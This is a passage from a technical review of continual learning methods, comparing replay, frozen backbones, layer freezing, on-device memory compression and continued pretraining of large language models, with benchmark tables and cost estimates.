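| PEC, the best earlier method | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
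| RanDumb | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| Network trained once on shuffled data | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

Both the random features and the correction improve RanDumb's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 28.6% to 19.0% without the random features and to 12.0% without the correction. RanDumb loses its lead when other methods can store more images. GDumb reached 61.2% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images and beat RanDumb by a percentage point on TinyImageNet with 2,000.

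An accuracy of 28.6% is too low for practical use, and the researchers advise against using RanDumb in real systems. RanDumb also needs a 2.5 GB matrix for its 25,000 features. The experiment still shows that a network trained from scratch in one pass, with little or no replay, learns features that are worse than random ones. This result doesn't apply to networks that train for many passes on plenty of stored data, which reached 77% on CIFAR-100 in the buffer tests by Cho and colleagues.

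The researchers also replaced the random features with those of a frozen, pretrained ViT-B/16 and added one class at a time. On photographs of cars, this method reached 67.1% accuracy, compared with 18.2% for SLCA, which keeps training the backbone. Prompt-based methods had very low accuracy, probably because prompts trained on two classes are of little use for later ones.

### Freezing only some layers

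A team that needs to adapt its backbone can still skip part of the backward pass by freezing the first $n$ layers and training the rest as usual. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so it can stop before the frozen layers, which saves all the compute it would have used on them.

The layer-freezing half of aL-SAR, by Seo and colleagues, chooses $n$ separately for every batch. It estimates how much each layer would learn from a batch by adding up squared gradients, the same quantity that EWC uses to measure importance. Let $I_i$ be this amount for layer $i$ on an average batch, and let $f_i$ and $b_i$ be the compute for the layer's forward and backward passes. With the first $n$ layers frozen, the learning per unit of compute is

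$$v_n = \frac{\sum_{i>n} I_i}{\sum_i f_i + \sum_{i>n} b_i}$$

For a particular batch $z$, freezing the first $n$ layers has a net benefit of

$$\max_m v_m \cdot \sum_{i \le n} b_i \;-\; \sum_{i \le n} I_i(z)$$

The left part estimates what the model could learn by using the saved compute on later batches, and the right part is what it fails to learn from the current batch. aL-SAR uses the $n$ with the largest benefit.

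Suppose each layer of a three-layer network needs one unit of compute forward and two backward, and the layers learn 1, 3 and 8 units from an average batch. Training all three gives 12/9, or 1.33 units learned per unit of compute. Freezing the first layer raises this to 11/7, or 1.57, and freezing the first two raises it to 8/5, or 1.6, the highest rate. The net benefit of freezing is the compute saved times this highest rate, minus the learning lost. That is 2 × 1.6 − 1 = 2.2 for one layer and 4 × 1.6 − 4 = 2.4 for two, so aL-SAR freezes two. If a batch contains a new class and every layer would learn twice as much from it, the benefits become 1.2 and −1.6, so aL-SAR freezes only one.

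Seo and colleagues compared this rule with three earlier ones, all of which need to know where one task ends and the next begins. The table shows the compute each rule saved and the final accuracy, both in percent.

| Freezing rule | CIFAR-10, compute saved | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, compute saved | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freezing | 0 | 72.43 | 0 | 50.49 |
| REMIND (fixed schedule) | 12.0 | 65.01 | 12.0 | 40.00 |
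| PTLF | 4.5 | 71.30 | 3.9 | 49.92 |
| EGERIA | 1.6 | 71.72 | 1.8 | 50.05 |
| aL-SAR's rule | 14.6 | 72.57 | 17.0 | 50.62 |

Seo and colleagues used the rule to train small adapters on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. It saved about 12%, and accuracy stayed within the range of random variation. Savings grow as training continues because the early layers learn less from later batches.

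The other half of aL-SAR, which picks stored images, helps most when the mix of classes keeps changing. When the ImageNet classes arrived in separate blocks, the full method ended at 37.25% accuracy and plain replay at 36.85%, so the full method's main benefit there is using less compute.

A method that is far behind the stream still cannot keep up after a 17% saving. If replay has a compute ratio of 6, freezing lowers it to about 5, and the model still misses four of every five batches.

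Training only small parts of the network can save more compute if it happens rarely. *Does Continual Learning Equally Forget All Parameters?* (2023) describes a method that periodically uses buffered examples to train only the last layer and the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. On a sequence of medical images, doing this every 1,500 steps gave the best balance of accuracy and compute. Because normalization layers sit throughout the network, the gradient still has to pass back through all of it, so most of the saving comes from the long gaps between these sessions.

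### DuoCL: a fast path and a slow path

Closed-form classifiers keep up with a fast stream but can't improve the backbone. Updating the backbone makes $G$ and $C$ wrong, because they were computed from the old backbone's features. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) calls this a stability-plasticity dilemma. DuoCL, by Arockiaraj and colleagues, updates both the classifier and the backbone, and corrects $G$ and $C$.

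The fast path adds every batch to $G$ and $C$ and rebuilds $W$ once every $K$ batches. The slow path trains the backbone on a random sample of the previous $K$ batches while the next $K$ arrive, then discards the sample, so DuoCL has no permanent replay buffer. The slow path's loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{main} + \alpha L_{aux} + \beta L_{drift}$$

$L_{main}$ is the usual classification loss, with $W$ held fixed so that only the backbone changes. $L_{aux}$ is the loss of an extra classifier used only during training. $L_{drift}$, a form of distillation, penalizes changes in the scores of old classes that are missing from the sample. For transformers, the slow path trains LoRA adapters instead of the backbone's own weights.

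After each backbone update, DuoCL runs the sample through the old and new backbones and gets two sets of features, $F_{pre}$ and $F_{post}$. It then finds the matrix $T$ that best turns the old features into the new ones:

$$T = \left(F_{pre}^\top F_{pre} + \gamma I\right)^{-1}\left(F_{pre}^\top F_{post} + \gamma I\right)$$

If $F_{post} = F_{pre}T$, then $F_{post}^\top F_{post} = T^\top F_{pre}^\top F_{pre} T$, so DuoCL replaces $G$ with $T^\top G T$ and $C$ with $T^\top C$. In the cats-and-dogs example, suppose an update doubles the second feature. $T$ then has 1 and 2 on its diagonal, and the corrected totals are

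$$T^\top G T = \begin{pmatrix}6&6\\6&24\end{pmatrix} \qquad T^\top C = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&6\end{pmatrix}$$

These are exactly the totals that the four images would give with the new features.

The correction assumes that one matrix describes the feature change for all images, including old classes that the sample may not contain, but real updates are less regular. With 250 images and 2,048 features, the sample also provides no information about most directions, and there the $\gamma$ terms keep $T$ from changing the features much. Small, frequent updates are therefore safer than large ones.

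The table compares DuoCL's online accuracy, in percent, with that of the best of eight older methods at compute budgets of three, two and one forward passes per batch.

| Dataset and method | Three passes | Two passes | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DuoCL | 64.80 | 64.68 | 64.26 |
| CIFAR-10, best older method | 64.35 (replay) | 61.18 (replay) | 55.73 (aL-SAR) |
| CIFAR-100, DuoCL | 36.64 | 36.60 | 36.47 |
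| CIFAR-100, best older method | 28.56 (replay) | 25.04 (replay) | 19.43 (replay) |
| CLEAR-10, DuoCL | 92.70 | 92.67 | 92.63 |
| CLEAR-10, best older method | 87.04 (ACE) | 83.73 (aL-SAR) | 80.57 (aL-SAR) |
| CLEAR-100, DuoCL | 83.96 | 83.94 | 83.92 |
| CLEAR-100, best older method | 76.63 (ACE) | 72.36 (ACE) | 62.66 (ACE) |

On CLEAR-100 with the smallest compute budget, plain replay scored 52.19%, more than 30 points below DuoCL. ACE also beat replay on both CLEAR datasets, while aL-SAR beat replay only at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10 and CLEAR-100 and at the two smallest budgets on CLEAR-10. Neither ACE nor aL-SAR beat replay on CIFAR-100.

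DuoCL's accuracy barely changes with the budget. On CLEAR-100 it lost 0.04 points when the compute fell by two thirds, even though the slow path had far less compute for the backbone. Most of its lead here must therefore come from the closed-form classifier, which learns from every batch at any budget. Comparing it with a frozen-backbone version would have tested this directly, but that version wasn't included. The running totals give recent labels no extra weight, so DuoCL probably benefits less than other methods from neighboring images that share a label.

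Other tests include the frozen version. In one, a pretrained ViT-B/16 learned new classes in a single pass, with storage for 500 images and enough compute to train on each arriving batch once. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Replay | Frozen backbone | DuoCL | Full training on shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 44.85 | 85.55 | 87.78 | 89.50 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic versions) | 40.99 | 68.24 | 71.31 | 76.78 |
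| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 30.21 | 59.12 | 57.98 | 63.82 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 31.66 | 82.86 | 82.91 | 82.81 |

The frozen version beat every older method on all four datasets. Adapting the backbone added two to three points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, made no difference on birds and slightly lowered accuracy on sketches. When classes overlapped in time, DuoCL beat the frozen version in all 12 comparisons, by as much as 5.69 points. Arockiaraj and colleagues also tested the method on CIFAR-100 by adding its parts in steps. Final accuracy rose from 81.70% with the fast path alone to 85.29% with basic backbone training, and to 86.63% with the other two losses. That test does not isolate the effect of correcting the totals.

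### How far the results depend on pretraining

Frozen features may work well only if the test images resemble the pretraining data. *CIFNet* (2025), which also freezes its backbone, acknowledges this limitation. It can be severe. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) tests two sets of artificial images that a simple classifier could tell apart from their raw pixels. A classifier on the features of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet could not tell them apart at all. The backbone had discarded the necessary information, and no formula for $W$ can recover it.

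Data that is less artificial can cause the same problem. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026) tests a frozen-backbone method on 100 kinds of object in six visual styles. The method did worse than DUCA, an older method that retrains its backbone, only on doodles drawn in 20 seconds, but that was enough to put it behind overall. Doodles have no texture, and the backbone had learned from natural images.

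Retraining the backbone does not always solve the problem. In *PACE* (2026), a pretrained audio model did worse on sound tasks that differed from its pretraining. On broad tasks, adapting the backbone to the first batch of data improved accuracy on that data but not on later tasks. The method therefore still starts from a closed-form classifier on frozen features.

DuoCL's results show how much adaptation helps when the mismatch is moderate. Arockiaraj and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR images and then on versions with added noise or altered contrast. Adapting the backbone instead of freezing it raised accuracy by 3.61 points on the noisy images and 4.00 points on those with altered contrast. Adaptation also gave consistently higher online accuracy across the months of the Flickr stream.

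Those gains are smaller than the gain from a better backbone. With the frozen version, replacing ViT-S/16 with the larger ViT-B/16 raised accuracy by 13.5 points on ImageNet-R and 12.2 on sketches, but required about four times the compute per prediction.

To estimate how much accuracy it would lose by freezing the backbone, a team can extract features from a sample of its own labeled data, solve for $W$ once, and compare the result with training the whole network on the same sample. In the tests with the pretrained ViT-B/16 in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, frozen features trailed full training on all the data by 7 points on CIFAR-100, 20 on cars and 22 on ImageNet-R. If the gap is a few points, a frozen backbone is probably the best use of limited compute. If it is 20 points, the team should look for a backbone pretrained on more similar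 data, or train its current one if there isn't one.

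## Learning on small devices

A team with a server can keep its old data on cheap disks, but on a small device the data, the network and the training step must share a few megabytes of memory or less. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 70 systems that learn on microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips inside sensors, wearables and appliances. These chips typically have on the order of a megabyte of RAM, run below 500 MHz and use less than half a watt.

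Microcontrollers store the program and the frozen weights in flash memory. Writing to flash takes a lot of energy, and on many microcontrollers a running program can only read it. The replay buffer and everything else that changes during learning therefore have to fit in RAM. A chip with 512 KB of RAM has room for five 100 KB photographs and little else. Pavan and colleagues treat peak RAM as the limit that decides whether a method can run.

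Some devices don't need to use RAM for replay. A pressure sensor whose readings drift only needs its latest calibration, but a brain-computer interface that learns new commands needs replay to keep the old ones.

### Boards with gigabytes of memory

Storage is cheap on larger devices, such as the Nvidia Jetson boards in robots and cameras. *Cost-effective On-device Continual Learning over Memory Hierarchy with Miro* (Ma, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) used a Jetson TX2 with 8 GB of RAM. A 256 GB memory card for it cost about $20 at the time, though cards have since become much more expensive. The system kept a small replay buffer of old data in RAM and the rest in storage, and during training it swapped examples in the buffer for others from storage.

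Swapping examples from a memory card into the buffer used about 0.1 watts on boards with power budgets of 10 to 15 watts. Replacing the whole buffer on every pass through the data required reading 3.8 MB a second for CIFAR-100, while a memory card can deliver about 100 MB a second. Replacing only a fifth of the buffer gave most of the gain in accuracy. The method writes each example to the card once, so it causes little wear.

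The GPU used the largest share of the energy that training added, so a bigger buffer in RAM uses more energy because the model trains on more examples. Increasing the buffer from 18,000 to 30,000 examples did not noticeably improve accuracy. Miro therefore chooses the buffer size again for each task. It tries 14 random combinations of old and new examples, training briefly on 5% of the data. It then drops the less accurate combinations and picks the remaining one that gains the most accuracy per joule. These trials add 7% to 10% overhead to training.

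In small and medium-sized tests, Miro used 7% to 66% less energy than competing systems and was 1.35 to 15.37 points more accurate. On ImageNet split into 50 stages, it used 46% less energy than CarM, an earlier system with fixed buffer sizes. Ma and colleagues ran that test on a server and assumed that a future device would use a similar amount of energy.

### Why training needs more memory than prediction

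During prediction, a chip can overwrite a layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it. Training doesn't allow this. Suppose a layer computes $y = Wx + b$ from its input $x$, with weights $W$ and biases $b$ (numbers added to the output). The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,x^\top \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

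Computing the gradient for a layer's weights requires that layer's input, so the chip has to store the input of every layer it trains until the backward pass reaches that layer. These stored values, called activations, take up memory in addition to the gradients and the optimizer state, and their memory use grows with the number of trained layers and the batch size.

The gradient for the biases doesn't contain $x$. TinyTL, an earlier method, takes advantage of this by training only the biases and some small added modules and freezing the other weights. *MemFLoRA* (2026) credits TinyTL with showing that activations dominate the memory used in on-device training, and applies the same idea to LoRA adapters for image networks. Another way to reduce memory use is to save only some activations and recompute the rest. In a network with 100 equal layers, saving every tenth output means holding about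 20 outputs at a time instead of 100. This adds roughly one extra forward pass, or a third more compute.

The simplest option is to train only the last layer. Kwon, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) did this in *LifeLearner* on an STM32H747 microcontroller, which they limited to 512 KB of RAM and 1 MB of flash. They first shrank the network's layers to a fifth of their original width. The table shows what the chip needed on CIFAR-100, including the time and energy to learn one new class from ten images.

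| What the chip does | RAM | Flash | Time | Energy | Accuracy on ten new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 75 KB | 428 KB | 561 ms | 128 mJ | none learned |
| Also trains the classifier | 185 KB | 691 KB | 579 ms | 134 mJ | 17.6% |
| Also replays compressed features | 236 KB | 825 KB | 832 ms | 195 mJ | 39.3% |

Training one layer more than doubled RAM use but increased the time by only 3%. Replay used another 51 KB of memory and more than doubled accuracy, though it made learning about 45% slower and more energy-intensive. On spoken keywords, replay raised accuracy from 20.9% to 53.4% using only 31 KB.

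### The energy cost of external memory

An engineer whose data doesn't fit on the chip can add a separate memory chip, but each read from it uses far more energy than a calculation because the signal has to leave the chip and travel along much longer wires. By common estimates for older 45-nanometer chips, reading one 32-bit number from external memory takes about 640 picojoules, compared with about 4 for multiplying two such numbers.

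For a network with 3.7 MB of 8-bit weights that performs 220 million multiply-adds per image, the arithmetic takes about 0.07 millijoules per image, at 0.3 picojoules per low-precision multiply-add. Reading the weights once from external memory takes about 0.6 millijoules. A complete chip uses much more energy than either figure because it also runs instructions and moves data internally.

*Hypnos* (Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel, 2026) points out that replay often depends on external memory. This is consistent with the 0.1 watts that Ma and colleagues measured for swapping, because their system read a small image from storage and then performed hundreds of millions of operations on it. External memory accounts for more of the energy use when a chip has to fetch weights or large stored features and does comparatively little arithmetic on them.

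### Storing features for replay

Latent replay stores a middle layer's output for each image instead of the image itself. The network's early layers stay frozen and process each image only once. Replay starts from the stored features, so it skips the early layers in both the forward and the backward pass.

Storing features instead of images always saves compute but doesn't always save memory. In Kwon and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test with the full-sized network, uncompressed features for 900 images added 14.2 MB, or about 16 KB per image, while the original images are 3 KB each. The features become smaller than the images only after compression.

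**Fewer bits per number.** Networks usually store features as 32-bit numbers. In *A TinyML Platform for On-Device Continual Learning with Quantized Latent Replays*, Ravaglia, Rusci and colleagues (2021) reduced them to 8 bits (quantization). With 3,000 stored examples, this cut the buffer to a quarter of its size and lowered accuracy by 0.26 points. Using 7 bits saved only a little more memory and lowered accuracy by up to 5 points.

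More than 90% of the features in Kwon and colleagues' network are zero. Their system stores only the nonzero values and a bitmap that marks their positions with one bit per feature. For $n$ features, $z$ of them nonzero, this takes $4z + n/8$ bytes. With 4,096 features, a tenth of them nonzero, the size falls from 16.4 KB to about 2.1 KB with no loss of information.

**Product quantization** cuts a list of features into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a codebook. The codebook is learned before deployment and never changes. In Hypnos, the stored layer has 49 positions with 160 features each, or 31.3 KB at four bytes per feature. The device cuts the features at each position into 16 pieces and stores one byte per piece, so an example takes up 49 × 16 = 784 bytes. Guedes and colleagues report this as a 40-fold saving, which is relative to four-byte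 features. Relative to 8-bit features, the saving is tenfold. The codebook takes up about another 41 KB at one byte per value.

| Compression | Size of one example | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers (Ravaglia and colleagues) | a quarter of the original | 0.26 |
| 7-bit numbers (Ravaglia and colleagues) | about 22% of the original | up to 5 |
| Bitmap (Kwon and colleagues, CIFAR-100) | 16 KB → 1.7 KB | 0 |
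| Bitmap and product quantization (same test) | 16 KB → 0.56 KB | 0.6 |
| Product quantization (Guedes and colleagues) | 31.3 KB → 0.78 KB | 0.7 to 2.4 |

The largest memory saving in Kwon and colleagues' system came from the network, where storing the frozen layers and their activations in 8 bits cut total memory from 40.4 MB to 15.5 MB. This lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 but by 5.1 points on spoken keywords, so engineers should measure the loss separately for each application.

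The choice of layer matters even more than compression. Ravaglia and colleagues tested on CORe50, a set of short videos of 50 objects, using VEGA, a ten-core research chip. With features from a middle layer, accuracy reached 75.2%, but the buffer took up 98.3 MB and learning from an image took 8.4 seconds. With features from the last layer, the buffer took up 3 MB and learning from an image took 73 milliseconds, but accuracy fell to 67.2%.

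### Class prototypes

Like iCaRL, a device can classify an image by the nearest class average, called a prototype, and it can keep these averages up to date without any backward pass. When a labeled example with features $z$ arrives, the prototype of its class $k$ becomes

$$\mu_k \leftarrow \frac{c_k\,\mu_k + z}{c_k + 1}$$

where $c_k$ is the number of earlier examples of that class. With 1,024 features at two bytes each, a class takes up 2 KB no matter how many examples the device has seen, and 50 classes take up about 100 KB. The closed-form classifier from the previous section would also need its matrix $G$, which at this size takes up 4.2 MB and doesn't fit on most microcontrollers. Prototypes give up the correction for correlated features that $G$ provides.

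Prototypes need more precision than the rest of the network. A prototype is an average, so after 300 examples, a new example moves it by only 1/301 of the difference between that example and the prototype. In 8 bits, most of these changes would round to zero and the prototype would stop changing, so Guedes and colleagues store prototypes in 16 bits.

### Hypnos and other recent systems

Replay can improve a network's features, which prototypes and closed-form classifiers can't, but it needs memory and energy. Hypnos, published in November 2026, uses prototypes on the device and replay on its charger. During the day, the device runs a frozen network, updates the prototypes from each labeled image and saves the compressed features. At night, the charger adds these features to a buffer of 7,000 examples, trains the later layers with replay and sends the new weights back. The buffer takes 5.48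 MB, and the charger needs about 10 MB in total.

The table compares Hypnos with Ravaglia and colleagues' system on the CORe50 test. The test starts with a batch of ten classes, followed by 390 batches that are each a 300-frame video of one object.

| | Hypnos, 8-bit activations | Hypnos, 16-bit activations | VEGA, middle layer | VEGA, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.6% | 81.6% | 75.2% | 67.2% |
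| Memory on the device | 4.35 MB | 4.71 MB | 107.4 MB | 6.04 MB |
| Time per image | 7.79 s | 10.54 s | 8.4 s | 0.073 s |
| Energy per image | 0.26 J | 0.35 J | 0.51 J | about 0.005 J |

The last energy figure is VEGA's power multiplied by its time. Guedes and colleagues list a value ten times smaller, which doesn't match their own power and time figures.

Hypnos also uses a newer network than Ravaglia and colleagues used, which probably explains some of its lead. But when Guedes and colleagues ran both methods on the same network, the day-and-night method matched or beat ordinary latent replay wherever they split the network, and it needed less compute.

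Its speed is a bigger weakness. Running the frozen network takes almost all of the 7.79 seconds, so the device can classify only about one image every eight seconds. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet, so the timing comes from a prototype on a reprogrammable chip, scaled to a planned clock speed, and the power figure comes from design software.

The device has only about 124 KB for the day's compressed features, enough for some 160 images, or 20 minutes of continuous use. After that, it has to discard examples or return to the charger. Nightly training on the charger is less of a problem, taking about 1.5 seconds per new image, or 25 minutes for a thousand.

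Other recent work reduces the resources needed for the training step itself. Kwon and colleagues and Ravaglia and colleagues used 8-bit numbers only for the frozen layers, but *MicroQonv* (2026) trains with as few as 6 bits by letting small blocks of numbers share a scale. An object detector fine-tuned with these block scales scored 54.1 on a 100-point measure of precision, compared with 9.1 when each whole array of numbers shared one scale. The paper also includes a test with latent replay. *ImageHD* (2026) uses hyperdimensional computing, which represents each class by a very long vector and typically learns by adding vectors together.

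### Object detection with 100 KB for replay

Object detection is harder to fit on small devices because the model has to locate objects as well as name them, which depends on features from many positions in the image. *AHC* (Wilson, 2026) targets microcontrollers with 256 to 512 KB of RAM, which typically have less than 100 KB left for replay. A feature map with 14 × 14 positions and 64 four-byte features at each position takes about 50 KB, so at most two would fit.

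AHC (adaptive hierarchical compression) reduces this in two steps. It averages the features over all positions, which leaves 64 numbers, and a small network then compresses those to ten. Before each new task, five gradient steps adapt the network to the new data. The ten numbers take 40 bytes. Wilson adds 48 bytes for the label, the object's position and several scores that decide which examples to keep, so each example takes 88 bytes and the 100 KB budget holds 1,163 examples. However, the listed extras add up to only 40 bytes, not 48, which would make room for 1,280.

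Bookkeeping data therefore takes up more than half of each example, and storing the scores in fewer bits would probably make room for hundreds more examples. Averaging over positions also discards where the object was, so replay can protect the model's ability to name objects but not to locate them.

The 100 KB also covers only the buffer, while AHC uses an EWC penalty and distillation as well. For the model's 2.5 million weights, the values EWC stores alone take up 20 MB at four bytes each, about 40 times the RAM of the largest target chip. Even in 8 bits, the weights need 2.5 MB of flash, and these chips have 1 to 2 MB. Wilson ran the training on a desktop GPU and only estimated what a microcontroller would need. The paper's accuracy tables are still empty, with results marked as pending, so AHC's accuracy is unknown.

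### When time runs out before storage

*Continual Learning for 6-DoF Grasp Synthesis via Experience and Demonstrations* (Schiavi, Cramariuc et al., 2026) describes a robot that learns to grasp objects by keeping a list of past attempts while its network stays frozen. After every attempt, it saves 32 numbers describing the grasp and whether it worked. To choose a new grasp, it generates candidates and scores each one by the outcomes of similar past grasps. A person can also demonstrate a grasp, which the robot then tries to match to similar shapes in later scenes.

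In simulation, a robot practiced on ten categories of object in turn, with 100 attempts and at most five demonstrations for each. Its average success rate rose from 94.6% to 97.8%, and its success rate on any one category fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points after it had learned that category. Memory grew from 1.20 MB to 1.35 MB, or about 150 bytes per attempt. But the time to plan a grasp rose from about 0.76 seconds to 1.5 seconds, of which matching the demonstrations took 0.7 seconds.

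Without a time limit, matching time would grow in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The robot had fewer than 50 demonstrations, so matching took at least 14 milliseconds for each one. At that rate, 500 would take at least seven seconds. Schiavi and colleagues cap the total at one second, which would leave only two milliseconds for each of 500 demonstrations and could make the matches worse. They did not see worse matches and say that matching was not yet a bottleneck. But they measured these times on a desktop computer with a powerful GPU, the RTX 4090, and a robot's onboard computer would probably be slower.

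One suggestion is to match only demonstrations of the relevant kind of object. Leaving matching out lowered average success only from 98.1% to 97.1% in separate tests on each category. On the real robot, though, demonstrations supplied most of the grasps for screwdrivers and kitchen tools, so whether matching is worth the extra 700 milliseconds depends on what the robot has to pick up.

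## Updating the weights of a large language model

A company that updates a large language model can usually store all its old text but can't afford to train on much of it again. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the pretraining data of one of Nvidia's Nemotron models at about 20 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 80 TB, which costs about $1,600 a month to store in the cloud.

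A forward pass takes about two FLOPs per weight for each token, and the backward pass takes about twice that, so training takes about six. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is 420 billion FLOPs per token. An H100 GPU performs about $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second at the usual training precision, and a large run might sustain 40% of that. At AWS's reserved price from August 2026, about $5.20 per GPU-hour, training on a trillion tokens costs about $1.5 million. Training on all 20 trillion tokens costs about $30 million, which would pay for storing them for 1,500 years. *Adaptive Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (Smith, Valkov and colleagues) also puts the cost of such updates in the millions of dollars.

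Developers usually add new text by continued pretraining, which means training the existing model further to predict the next token. Web text mixes subjects, so there is no clear end to a task at which a method like EWC can measure which weights mattered for it. Researchers usually treat each new crawl or dataset as a stage instead. Sorting the text by subject to create boundaries doesn't help, because a model trained on one subject area after another did poorly in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024), which recommends mixing the subjects.

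Sampling old and new text in proportion to their size doesn't work because the model would see too little new text. Thede and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of legal or German text to a model that had already seen 20 trillion tokens. With proportional sampling, 99.98% of the training mix would be old text.

### What a share of old text costs

Suppose an update has $N$ tokens of new text, and a share $s$ of all its training tokens is replay. If the total is $T$, the new text makes up $(1-s)T = N$, so

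$$T = \frac{N}{1-s}$$

If replayed old text makes up 10% of the training mix, training on the same amount of new text takes 1.11 times as much compute, and at 50% it takes twice as much. Engineers can also keep total compute fixed and train on less new text, which Ibrahim and colleagues call compute-equivalent replay.

Thede and colleagues trained a 12-billion-weight Nemotron model with several shares of replay, keeping the total fixed at about 12.4 billion tokens. The table shows how much the model forgot, measured by the rise in its loss on held-out text from the original training data and by its drop in percentage points on multiple-choice benchmarks. A rise of 0.1 in the loss means the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average.

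| New text and replay share | Cost of the same new text | Rise in loss on old text | Benchmark points lost | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, 0% | 1.00 | 0.553 | 12.2 | 0.972 |
| Legal, 10% | 1.11 | 0.125 | 6.7 | 0.967 |
| Legal, 20% | 1.25 | 0.082 | 5.5 | 0.970 |
| Legal, 50% | 2.00 | 0.024 | 3.6 | 0.992 |
| German, 0% | 1.00 | 0.407 | 9.6 | 1.793 |
| German, 17% | 1.20 | 0.122 | 6.7 | 1.810 |
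| German, 32% | 1.47 | 0.077 | 4.9 | 1.813 |
| German, 65% | 2.86 | 0.051 | 2.9 | 1.872 |

The first 10% of replay removed almost half of the benchmark loss on the legal update. Raising replay from 20% to 50% reduced the loss by only 1.9 more points and would take 60% more compute for the same amount of new text. The small language model in the TRACE tests also gained little from replaying more than about half of its past data.

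Replay hardly slowed the learning of new text in these runs, partly because the new dataset was small. Without replay, the model went through the legal text about two and a half times, so a modest share of replay only replaced repeat passes. A team with more new text than it can train on once would have to skip more of it to make room for replay. Thede and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between rows mean little.

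Merging the old and updated models costs almost no compute and needs no old text. The engineer trains on new text alone and then averages the two sets of weights:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{old} + \lambda\,\theta_{new}$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, the German model dropped 5.2 benchmark points and had a loss of 1.815 on new text, about the same as with 32% replay. But its loss on old text rose by 0.289, compared with 0.077 with replay. Merging protected the multiple-choice scores much better than the model's general ability to predict old text. Merging is a useful baseline because a replay method that can't beat it on the skills a team cares about isn't worth the extra compute.

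### Continued pretraining against full retraining

In 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues started with models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English text collection. They continued training them on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. For comparison, they trained new models from scratch on the old and new text together. The table gives the final loss of the models with 405 million weights.

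| Training | Pile loss after SlimPajama | SlimPajama loss | Pile loss after German | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% replay | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% replay | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% replay | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% replay | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Full retraining | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

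Before the update, the model's loss on the Pile, its mostly English pretraining dataset, was 2.17. Training on German without replaying any Pile data raised that loss by 1.39, which means the model gave the correct next English token about a quarter of its former probability. With 25% replay, the average of the Pile and German losses equaled that of full retraining, and the update used 200 billion tokens instead of 500 billion. When the new data was SlimPajama, an update with 5% replay came within 0.02 of full retraining's average loss with half the tokens.

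A model with about 10 billion weights gave similar results. With 5% replay, its average loss was 1.89, compared with 1.87 for full retraining. Its loss on the Pile was still 0.07 higher than the retrained model's, but its loss on SlimPajama was slightly lower, which made the difference in average loss smaller.

Most language models finish pretraining with a low learning rate, and a model that continued at that rate learned the least German. Raising the rate to its original peak and lowering it again worked best for learning the new text but increased forgetting, which replay then had to offset.

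These savings assume that the old model already exists. They grow with the number of updates, since full retraining repeats all the earlier training each time. If $n$ equal batches of text arrive and the team retrains after each one, it processes $n(n+1)/2$ batches in total, which is 78 for twelve batches. If it instead trains on the first batch and then adds each of the others with replay making up 20% of each update, it processes the equivalent of $1 + 11/0.8$, or about 15 batches.

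*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour et al., 2025) tested a longer sequence of 114 monthly web crawls, from May 2013 to July 2024. A model with 3 billion weights trained on 440 billion tokens in total, with 110 billion from the first month and the rest split equally among the later months. Retraining from scratch about every two years instead produced seven models and used 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many.

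The next table shows losses relative to the last retrained model, so lower is better and a negative number means a lower loss than that model's. CORE is the average accuracy, in percent, on 22 general tests.

| Method | Older months | Current month | Future months | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 | 49.6 |
| 50% replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 | 50.1 |
| 50% replay, learning rate falling over the years | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 | 49.3 |
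| Equal tokens from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 | 49.4 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 | 49.0 |
| Distillation (LwF) | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 | 49.6 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 50.6 |

With 50% replay and a falling learning rate, continued pretraining nearly matched retraining on older months and beat it on current months, because the latest retrained model can be up to two years old.

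The comparison favors continued pretraining in one respect, because the final continued model was trained on 440 billion tokens and the last retrained model on only 220 billion. When Li and colleagues limited the continued model to 220 billion tokens, it trailed retraining slightly at 50% replay, by 0.024 on older months and 0.042 on current ones. However, it used less than a fifth as many tokens as the seven retrained models combined.

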